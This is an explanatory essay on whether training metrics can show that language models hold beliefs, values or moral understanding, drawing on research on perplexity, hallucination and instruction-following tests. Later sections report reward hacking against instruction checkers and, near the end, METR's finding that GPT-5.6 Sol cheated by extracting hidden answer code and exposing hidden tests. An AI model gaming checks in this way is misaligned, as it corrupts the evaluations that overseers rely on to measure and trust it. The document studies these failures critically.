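# Whether training metrics can show that a language model has beliefs, values or moral understanding

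## What do the training metrics measure, and what are they said to show?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies track a model's progress by measuring how well it predicts text, how often it does what a prompt asks, and how often people prefer its answers to another model's. People also say that a model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia, values honesty, or understands why a request is cruel. They disagree about whether the measurements support these psychological descriptions.

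Critics say training metrics provide no evidence that a language model has beliefs, values or moral understanding, because no such metric measures truth, intention or moral understanding. Others reply that beliefs and values are evident in patterns of behaviour, or in the function of some internal state, and that training scores were never the right evidence for them.

### How developers make a chat model

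In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a huge amount of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token slightly more probable. The training objective is the quantity these adjustments are meant to improve. In pretraining, it is the next-token loss, which falls as predictions get better.

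Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that good prediction does not by itself make a useful or safe assistant. A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. It may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are a common kind of document.

Developers then continue training the model on prompts paired with good replies, which is called instruction tuning. The objective is usually still next-token prediction, but the text to predict is now what a helpful assistant would write.

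In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, each reply receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on people's comparisons of pairs of replies. For maths problems or code, a program can supply the reward by checking the final answer or running tests. AI systems can also judge replies in place of people. Fortune (2026) described one such method at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which the model criticises and revises its own responses during training using written principles, so that human feedback is no longer the only guide.

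### Four measures and their uses

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, and lower is better. If a model gives every token of a passage, as it comes, a probability of one in four, its perplexity on that passage is 4. It is as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A model that gives every token a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2 and is the better predictor. (Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the model's average surprise per token.)

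An instruction-following score is the share of prompts on which the output meets the stated requirements. If a test contains 500 prompts like "Describe a heron in two sentences without using the word 'bird'" and the model complies on 410 of them, it scores 82%. A completely wrong description of a heron still passes if it is two sentences long and avoids the word.

A preference rating is a human judgement that one output is better than another. For example, when a user asks how to turn down a friend's wedding invitation, a rater might prefer a warm reply to a brusque one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, on thousands of these ratings so that it can score replies itself. It might give the warm reply 2.1 and the brusque one 0.3, on a scale that is arbitrary except that higher is better.

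Some of these quantities steer training, some serve to compare models, and most do both.

| Measure | Role in training | Role in comparing models |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Falls whenever next-token loss falls, so pretraining improves it directly | Standard score on text that developers kept out of training |
| Instruction-following score | Can act as a reward where a program can check the requirements | Main use |
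| Preference rating | Supplies the data for a reward model, or trains the chat model directly | Gives a win rate of one model against another |
| Reward-model score | Main use: it is the reward in much of RLHF | Sometimes a cheap substitute for human raters |

All four are proxy metrics. People measure or optimise them because they cannot directly measure what they care about, such as knowledge or good conduct. When a metric is also a training target, a high value shows for certain only that training succeeded in raising it.

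### Belief, value, intention and moral awareness

Philosophers use "propositional attitude" for a mental state directed at a proposition, such as believing that something is so, or wanting or intending it to be so. Suppose a nurse sees a label listing ten times the usual dose.

- To believe something is to take it to be so, as she takes the label to be wrong.
- To value something is to hold it worth protecting or promoting, and not just on one occasion, as she holds the safety of her patients.
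- To intend something is to be set on bringing it about, as she is set on stopping the injection.
- To be morally aware is to notice what matters morally in a situation, here that keeping quiet would wrong someone.

These are plain-language definitions, and people who study models often use others. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines a model's values as the "latent and stable preference structure" in its subjective judgements across many contexts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes the character the company wants its model to have. It explains "good values" as "genuine care and ethical motivation" together with the practical wisdom to apply them. A model whose survey answers are always consistent could meet the first definition without meeting the second.

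*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) goes further in defining intention by behaviour, without referring to the model's internals. In its example, a user reports a heart attack and the model tells the user to call an ambulance. If the model switches to recommending aspirin when told that an ambulance is already coming, then by this definition it intended the user to call one. Two people can therefore agree on every observation and still disagree about whether a model intends anything, because they mean different things by the word.

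### Who ascribes attitudes to models, and who objects

Developers do attribute beliefs and values to their models, though with hedges. Much of Anthropic's constitution is a statement of aims, and Anthropic warns in the preface that the model's behaviour may fall short of them. It also explains there that it uses words normally reserved for humans because it expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts, given how much human text went into its training. But Anthropic also writes that current models may have picked up "mistaken beliefs or flawed values" in training. Read literally, that presupposes that the models have beliefs and values.

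Some researchers are less cautious. *Do LLMs Have Values?* compares models' answers with the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire, using 95,000 items of human data and some 150,000 queries to models. It reports a "crystallized value core" in the more advanced models. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a model that learns to imitate human argument also picks up the values implicit in it, and that these values always guide its responses in the background. As an example, it claims that no model would suggest human flesh as a raw material for a paperclip factory, and that the probability of such an answer is zero. This is overstated, since a language model ordinarily gives every possible token some probability, however small. The example also relies on inferring a model's values from its answers, which is the step that critics dispute.

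*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which many ordinary users also attribute some degree of conscious experience to chat models, and do so more as they grow familiar with them. These studies concern consciousness rather than beliefs or values, but they suggest that people readily attribute minds to systems that produce fluent text.

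On the other side, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, write that a model has "no preferences, motivations, or internal states beyond the numerical activations that encode statistical associations". Quattrociocchi made the same case in Scientific American in 2026. In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, he asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never seen a body and has only read millions of patient reports, but whose explanations sound right. He argues that a language model is in that position about everything, and that it "cannot form beliefs, revise them or check its output against the world". The Oxford legal scholar Ignacio Cofone similarly said, in an interview for IBM's *The AI ethics illusion*, that moral-sounding output is a plausible continuation of a prompt and not any kind of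 moral reasoning.

### The critics' argument, step by step

Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not number their premises, but the part of their case that concerns metrics comes out roughly like this:

1. Pretraining makes the text in the training data more probable, and perplexity measures how well it has succeeded. Neither the objective nor the score separates true sentences from false ones that are equally common.
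2. Instruction-following scores, preference ratings and reward-model scores all apply to outputs. They register whether an output meets a requirement or pleases a judge, whatever produced it.
3. A system with no beliefs, values or moral understanding could therefore do well on all of them.
4. A good score supports the claim that a system has an attitude only to the extent that systems without the attitude would tend to score worse.
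5. So good scores do not establish that a model believes, values or morally understands anything.

The argument is sensible and its conclusion is modest, but people infer at least three different things from it: that the scores are weak evidence of attitudes, that they are no evidence of attitudes, or that the model has no attitudes.

Premise 3 is only about what could happen, so together with premise 4 it supports only the conclusion that a good score is weak evidence of attitudes. A person can have a fever without having flu, but a fever is still some evidence of flu, because people with flu have fevers more often than people without it. To conclude that a good score is no evidence, the critic has to add that a model without attitudes is just as likely to get one as a model with them. That may be true of some scores, but the critic needs to argue for it score by score.

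The step to "no attitudes" is a much longer one. Let *A* stand for "this model has beliefs" and *S* for "it scored well". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(\neg A \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(S \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

The left side is the odds that the model has beliefs once you know the score. The last fraction is the odds you started with, and the middle fraction is the strength of the evidence. Suppose you start at 20% (a made-up figure), which is odds of 1 to 4. If a good score is one and a half times as likely from a model with beliefs as from one without, the odds become 1.5 to 4, or about 27%, so the score is weak evidence. If a good score is equally likely either way, the middle fraction is 1, so the score is no evidence and you stay at 20%. You would end up near zero only if you had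 a separate reason to start near zero, or if a good score counted heavily against belief, which the critics don't claim.

Failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there if the search would probably have found it. For example, searching a small flat and finding no piano is good evidence that there is no piano. But if premises 1 to 3 are right, measuring perplexity is not a way of searching for beliefs, so a perplexity score is not evidence for or against them.

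Not every critic reaches the third conclusion. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) objects only to the evidence, saying it is unclear whether the human-like signals a model gives after training reflect an internal state or are "merely learned behaviors". Quattrociocchi and colleagues do reach the third conclusion, for a separate reason based on what they think training produces. In their view, pretraining yields a map of which words tend to follow which, more scale only sharpens the map, and RLHF shifts the statistics of the output without creating anything like a desire or a commitment.

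If that account is correct, the third conclusion follows from it without any support from the metrics. Whether it is correct depends on what happens inside models and on what it takes to have a belief. Freire and colleagues, who are themselves sceptical of attributing human-like qualities to models, cite an experiment that gives some reason to doubt the account. A network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the network's behaviour changed. Such a representation may be far from a belief, but it is hard to describe as only a record of which moves tend to follow which.

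Cabitza and Colombo (2026) also question this inference in *Beyond Epistemia*. They agree that present models are not knowers in the way humans are. But they argue that even a complete description of how a model generates text would not determine the text's status as knowledge, any more than a description of ink settling on paper explains what writing is. Their claim is about the text and how people use it, so it does not attribute beliefs to the model.

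### Two senses of "grounding"

A critic who says that training metrics cannot justify saying a language model has beliefs could mean two things, and the numbered argument addresses only one.

A metric gives *evidential* grounding to a claim if a good score is good evidence for the claim. A training objective gives *constitutive* grounding to a belief or value if it is part of what makes an internal state that belief or value. A smoke alarm has something like both. Its record in factory tests is evidence that a beep indicates smoke. Even without those records, the beep would be a signal of smoke, rather than a noise that happens to coincide with it, at least partly because the makers designed the alarm to sound when there is smoke.

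For language models too, whether a metric is evidence of beliefs is a separate question from whether training on it helps make internal states beliefs. Next-token loss might be a poor indicator of beliefs even if training on it shaped internal states that amount to beliefs. A well-chosen score could also be decent evidence that beliefs had arisen some other way, even if the training objective contributed nothing to making any state a belief. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make an evidential point when they write that relying on benchmarks risks mistaking linguistic competence for competence in judging what is true. Their claim that RLHF creates no internal states resembling desires denies a constitutive link between training and desires, and it needs separate support.

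If intending an outcome just *is* adapting one's output in the right way, as on a definition like the one Ward and colleagues use, then a good enough test of that adaptation directly tests for the intention. Premise 3 would then fail for that test, because no system could show the full pattern of adaptation without having the intention. The premise would still hold for perplexity, which doesn't test for that pattern.

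### Construct validity

The evidential worry concerns what psychologists and educational testers have long called construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the trait its users say it measures. On an arithmetic test made up of long, wordy problems, a pupil who calculates well but reads slowly could get a poor mark, while one who memorised last year's paper could get a good one. The marks might be accurate and repeatable, but the test would still partly measure reading and memory.

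*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared leading language models' judgements of teaching with expert judgements and with how much the pupils learned. The models agreed with one another more than with the experts, and their judgements were often negatively correlated with the pupils' learning. Giving more weight to the models with better benchmark scores made the mismatch worse. A benchmark score can therefore mislead about performance even on a task that seems close to what the benchmark tests, and beliefs and values are further from what it tests than such a task is.

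Preference ratings raise a similar problem. If the kinder reply in every pair is also the more formal one, a model can match the ratings perfectly by learning formality. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built the Deep Value Benchmark, a test that deliberately correlates moral principles with surface features, because agreement with the ratings alone cannot show which of the two a model has learned.

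Validity is also hard to check when nobody has defined the trait. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 90% treated them as measurable, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. The 82% figure probably overstates the whole field's reliance on preferences, because they built the sample from four well-known papers, all closely tied to training on human preferences, and the work that cites them. The 79% figure is also uncertain, because annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. Still, only a very large error would bring it below half. Without a definition, readers can't tell whether a paper's scores measure values or something that merely correlates with them.

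## Does low perplexity show that a model tracks the truth?

Perplexity is the metric closest to what pretraining optimises, so we consider it first. A model tracks the truth on a topic if its outputs depend on what is true and not only on what people tend to write. A model could do this without having beliefs, but a system whose outputs had no connection with the truth would be a poor candidate for having beliefs about the world.

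### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

Take a text of $N$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_N$. The model gives each token a probability $p$ based on the tokens before it. The cross-entropy loss $L$ is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is its exponential:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Each term is the surprisal of one token, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A token with probability 1 adds 0, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. Researchers often report $L$ itself, called log-perplexity, which ranks models in the same order as perplexity.

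The formula contains only the probabilities of the tokens that are in the text. Whether the text is true doesn't enter into it.

Suppose that 60% of the texts containing the words "A goldfish's memory lasts for" continue with "seconds", which is a myth, and 40% continue with "months", which is right. (The percentages are made up.) If a model gives "seconds" probability $q$ and "months" the rest, its average loss on that word is

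$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where the model exactly matches the frequencies and has a loss of 0.67 nats. A model that gives the fact a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 1.82 nats. The perplexity is about 2.0 for the first model, which favours the myth, and 6.2 for the second, which favours the fact. Training on these texts would push the second model towards the first.

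The example leaves out context, which matters a lot. Suppose the 40% are all aquarium guides and the 60% are all jokes and forum posts. A model that can tell the two kinds of text apart could give the actual next word a probability of 0.95 in both, for a loss of only 0.05 nats. To do that, it has to learn what the guides state as well as what the jokes repeat, so prediction can reward learning the facts. But the same loss rewards predicting the myth in a joke just as much, and it doesn't determine which answer the model will give when someone simply asks.

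Some theorists define facts and hallucinations without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) uses a mathematical framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. By that definition, a model that repeats the goldfish myth from its training data has made no mistake.

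### Does training favour true answers over equally common false ones?

Models trained on contradictory text often give the correct answer, which might suggest that something in the training objective favours truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models trained from scratch. Each of 5,000 maths problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would assign 50% probability to the correct solution and 50% to all wrong solutions combined.

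When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) put 59.0% on the correct solution. The three smaller models showed no such preference. When the errors all came from one consistent false rule, no model favoured the truth, and the correct share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8%. (Krestnikov puts the shortfall below 50% down to the false solutions being slightly shorter.)

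The preference looks much bigger when researchers measure it the usual way, by comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one. The 86-million-parameter model scored 87.4% by that method. But a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of ten wrong answers 0.05 would score 100%, even though it puts as much probability on the wrong answers combined as on the correct one.

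The models did favour the truth over one kind of false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for that. Two further experiments meant to show that compression was the cause failed to do so. The models were also tiny and trained on school maths. Still, the result fits the formula. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn, but astrology, for example, is consistent enough to learn, and nothing obvious in next-token prediction would filter it out.

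### One wrong token in a long text

Even where the right output is beyond dispute, perplexity can miss an error. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved this for a task in which a model receives a string of 0s and 1s and has to copy it. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models, with "compact" position embeddings. This is a technical condition on how the model encodes the order of tokens, and most methods in use meet it.
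- The model always outputs the bit it gives the higher probability.
- No probability falls all the way to zero, so that the surprise at one token has a ceiling.
- There is some endless string of bits of which the model copies every opening stretch correctly, giving each bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, which is above one half.

Therefore, at every large enough length, the model copies some other string wrongly with a log-perplexity at most slightly above $-\ln(1-\gamma)$. If the model is certain of the first string ($\gamma = 0$), its log-perplexity on these wrongly copied strings approaches zero, the best possible score, as the length grows.

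The proof takes a long string that the model copies well and flips one bit. By an earlier theorem about such transformers, a change that small in proportion to the input barely alters the output probabilities, so the model still outputs the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. Log-perplexity is an average over all the bits, so one wrong bit has little effect on it when the string is long. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.001 to the flipped bit and 0.999 to each of the others. Its log-perplexity is 0.69 over 10 bits, which is poor, but only 0.008 over 1,000 bits, even though the copy contains the same error.

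As the loss on the miscopied string approaches zero, the gradient that training uses to adjust the weights also approaches zero, so training on that string would do very little to correct the error.

Veličković and colleagues then compared a string of all 0s with the same string ending in a 1. They tested a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose Google model with 4 billion parameters. In both models, as the strings got longer, the probability of copying the second string correctly fell sharply, while its log-perplexity moved closer to the first string's. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

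The theorem shows that such strings exist, but not how common they are, and copying bits has little practical importance. But true and false statements often differ by only a few words. A long biography with the wrong year of death can have nearly the same perplexity as the correct one, even though the year might be all the reader wanted to know.

### Accuracy and confidence

Averaging is only part of the trouble, and scoring fewer, more relevant tokens would reduce it. The other part comes from the logarithm, and it shows up even with a single token. Take a yes-or-no task on which a model is right a fraction $a$ of the time and always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$, its confidence. Then

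$$\text{log-perplexity} = -a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

| Accuracy ($a$) | Confidence ($c$) | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The model that is right 80% of the time scores worse than the one that is right 70% of the time, because each of its errors has a loss of $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.61 nats. At a confidence of 0.99, it would need to be right about 87% of the time to match the other model's score. Veličković and colleagues plot curves of this break-even accuracy, and for many increases in confidence, accuracy must rise by more than 5 to 10 percentage points to break even. Low confidence can also worsen a model's score. In the last two rows of the table, a less confident model that is right 90% of the time scores worse than a more confident one that is right 77% of the time.

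Perplexity reasonably penalises a model that is 99% confident and wrong one time in five, because its confidence is a bad guide to how far to trust its answers. This overconfidence is easy to fix in this simple case: if you lower the 80% model's confidence to 0.80 without changing any of its answers, its log-perplexity falls to 0.50 and it beats the 70% model. Perplexity therefore measures how well the probabilities fit the outcomes, which is useful but different from how often the model is right.

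Perplexity is least reliable as a guide to accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to judge parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The training strings had up to 16 bits, and the researchers saved a copy of the model every 100 steps over 5,000 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across the saved copies, so copies with lower perplexity were generally more accurate. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so copies with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities and was also one of the most confident.

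This result comes from one small model on a task known to be hard for transformers at new lengths, so it doesn't justify expecting a reversal in general. But it does show that a perplexity score is most reliable as a guide to text similar to the text it was measured on.

### Why prediction and grading produce confident errors

A model can also state falsehoods because it predicts well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

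Their argument starts with an easier task than writing, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting if you count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model sorts badly, it must also write errors:

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2\times\text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

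The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because a poorly calibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

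People's names don't predict their birthdays, so a model can only guess a birthday that its training text never mentioned. Kalai and colleagues therefore estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training data is true. They expect more errors if some of the sentences are false.

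The model's probabilities may still be sensible. For a person it has no information about, it might give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, which is the right degree of uncertainty. But the texts it learned from state birthdays without hedging, so it picks a date and states it the same way. A model that wrote "I don't know" instead would be more honest, but it would have a higher perplexity on obituaries because they do give the date.

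Later training is supposed to fix this, and it does reduce errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common grading schemes work against it by rewarding guesses. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

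They published a later version of the argument in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with a telling comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

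o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt stated that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time and scored slightly higher, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower before because it declined to answer more questions, not because it could answer fewer correctly.

They propose deducting points for errors and stating the scoring rule in the question. If an error loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. They tested this on four leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. With penalties of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The models guessed far too often even when the prompt stated the penalty.

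OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The lower bound also concerns pretrained models and facts that follow no pattern, and models rarely get national capitals wrong. But for one-off facts, a model that predicts well also produces falsehoods at a steady rate, so low perplexity can't rule them out.

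### Lower loss usually goes with more knowledge

Across ordinary models and questions, lower loss correlates strongly with better answers. The case against perplexity has so far relied on theorems, small models and awkward facts.

The clearest demonstration is from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They took 31 publicly available models from different organisations and measured how well each predicted web pages, code and maths papers recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. Perplexities per token are hard to compare because models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers used the loss per character instead. A model's loss is also the length to which it could compress the text, hence the title. They then compared the losses with scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and maths, including TriviaQA,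 a set of quiz questions.

The correlation between loss and average score was about −0.95 in each of the three areas (−1 would be a perfect straight line). The relationship was also nearly linear on most of the individual benchmarks. The losses of two such models are therefore very good evidence of which one will answer more quiz questions correctly.

Most of what people write about everyday facts is right, or at least the errors aren't all the same. A model therefore predicts the word after "The capital of Australia is" better if it has learned the answer. The training text contains millions of facts like that, so lowering the loss to a large extent means learning facts.

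Those models are from 2024 and before, and Huang and colleagues focused on models fresh from pretraining, since chat models are no longer trained just to predict arbitrary text. More recent results are mostly similar, with some exceptions. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) measured how close models' internal representations come to an ideal compression of their training data, which is related to loss but distinct from it. Across six families of open-weight models, those closer to the ideal tended to score higher on six benchmarks.

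*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models' pretraining loss with their accuracy on reasoning tasks after further training. Models with lower loss tended to be more accurate, but in three of the five groups, a model with lower loss was sometimes less accurate than one with higher loss.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for some of these exceptions in *The Coverage Principle*. Developers often have a model write many answers and keep the best one, or use reinforcement learning to make its rare good answers common. Both methods require the model to give good answers enough probability to appear at all. Because loss is an average, it can improve while some good answers become extremely rare. In a small experiment on finding routes through graphs, the model's fit to the data kept improving during training, while its chance of producing at least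 one correct answer in many attempts could get worse. They also prove that next-token prediction still tends to give good answers enough probability, which helps explain why the overall correlation is so strong.

### From a correlation to a single answer

A correlation across models describes averages, so it doesn't show whether a particular answer is true. When the popular answer to a question is wrong, a better predictor can be more likely to give it. In the goldfish example, a weak model might give "seconds" a probability of 0.3, "months" 0.2, and the other half to words that make no sense there, for a loss of 1.37 nats. A better model gives them 0.6 and 0.4 and loses 0.67. Its loss is about half the weak model's, and it would probably do better on a quiz, but it is twice as likely to repeat the myth.

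The correlation also doesn't show that every way of lowering the loss adds knowledge. Larger models trained on more data have both lower losses and higher scores, so much of the correlation could come from size and data. The exceptions in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* are what you would expect if loss reflected ability but didn't fully measure it.

A correlation between perplexity and TriviaQA scores is weaker evidence that a model has beliefs than that it tracks the truth, because both measure only the model's outputs. The correlation could be evidence of belief only if systems without beliefs did worse on both measures. A program that picks words at random would do badly on both, but a searchable encyclopedia would get many quiz questions right, and few people would say that it believes the answers.

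A very low perplexity on varied new text is good evidence that a model has learned a great deal of structure, and some of that structure is almost certainly about the world and not only about wording. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that compression always reflects some sensitivity to structure, even in a program that makes .zip files, but that compression alone doesn't show *what* the system has understood. Both points seem to apply to perplexity too.

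Whether a model that tracks the truth in order to predict text could count as having beliefs depends on what belief requires. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text on average, so it would not help much in finding out whether the model accepts a particular claim, such as the myth that goldfish forget within seconds. More useful tests would be to ask the model in several ways, to give it evidence against the myth and see whether its other answers change to match, or to look for an internal state that differs between statements it treats as true and those it treats as false.

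## Do instruction-following scores and human ratings show what a model intends or values?

Instruction-following scores and preference ratings seem to be better evidence of a model's intentions and values than perplexity, because they apply to the model's own replies. During the test, a model that does what people ask and earns their approval behaves like an assistant that intends to help, but a model without that intention can behave the same way.

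### Marking replies with a program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known instruction-following test. Each of its 541 prompts contains at least one instruction that a short program can check. There are 25 types of instruction, including a minimum number of words, a ban on commas, and a reply entirely in capitals.

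Under strict scoring, a reply passes only if it meets every checkable instruction in the prompt. This fails some good replies for trivial reasons. For example, if the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold text prevent a match. Loose scoring therefore also checks the reply without the asterisks, without its first line, without its last line, and with every combination of these changes, and passes it if any version passes. The email would then pass, but so could a reply that exceeds a word limit only because of its first line. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

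In one of the prompts, a user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count. Zhou and colleagues print a sensible reply that names John Gamgee, London and 1876, but a short reply that got all three facts wrong would also pass, while an excellent 500-word history of the rink would fail.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. They built a successor, IFBench, with 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Strong models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

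Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of instruction. The drop in scores on new instructions doesn't prove this by itself, because those instructions are also harder. A cleaner experiment kept the types of instruction the same and changed only the numbers in them. For instance, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently scored lower than models whose training included the tested range. Someone who understood "at most N sentences" and meant to comply would not need practice at each N, though a model could mean to comply and still be bad at counting.

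### Training on the checker

Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model using the checking program as the reward. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the general quality of replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, many ordinary models prioritized the recipe, while models trained with the checking program tended to prioritize the word rule.

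Yoon, Seo and colleagues found an extreme case in DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model (*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2026). Its reply to one request scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the researchers added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The checker gave that reply full marks, but it scored 2 out of 10 for quality. The requirement didn't force the model to abandon the request, since an explanation with five numbers in it is easy to write.

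They then trained small models, of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with the checker as the reward. Averaged over five set-ups, the IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. On prompts where the model failed the checker before training but passed afterwards, quality fell by about two points. The smallest model's average reply shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

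One weakness is that the quality scores came from other language models. Averaging several judges, as Yoon and colleagues did for the larger models, may not remove errors the judges share. Hardy and Kim found that even unanimous votes among models worsened the mismatch with pupils' learning. Some loss of quality is also unavoidable, since a recipe that can't repeat "the" will read badly. But Yoon and colleagues got a better trade-off by adding a small bonus for replies that were about as probable, given the request alone, as the original model's replies. With that bonus, the IFBench score still rose to 34.6 and quality stayed at 4.59, so much of the loss came from the original reward and not from the requirements.

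The first attempt at a repair rewarded replies for being probable, and it failed. The smallest model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is very predictable. Its quality score fell to 1.91, lower than with the checker alone.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 270-hour estimate

Harder tasks have the same problem, because a passing score doesn't show how the model did the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

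METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up, and its estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with those attempts:

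| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, it thinks the model is not much more capable than its best rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR writes that this did not change its conclusions, and the report is unflattering.

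METR found the cheating by examining what the model did, and a list of passes and failures would not have revealed it. A model that copies the answer gets the same mark as one that solves the task, so the mark is poor evidence that the model intended to solve the task as set. METR adds that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a pure measure of the model's inclinations either. A model could also break a rule because it misread the task.

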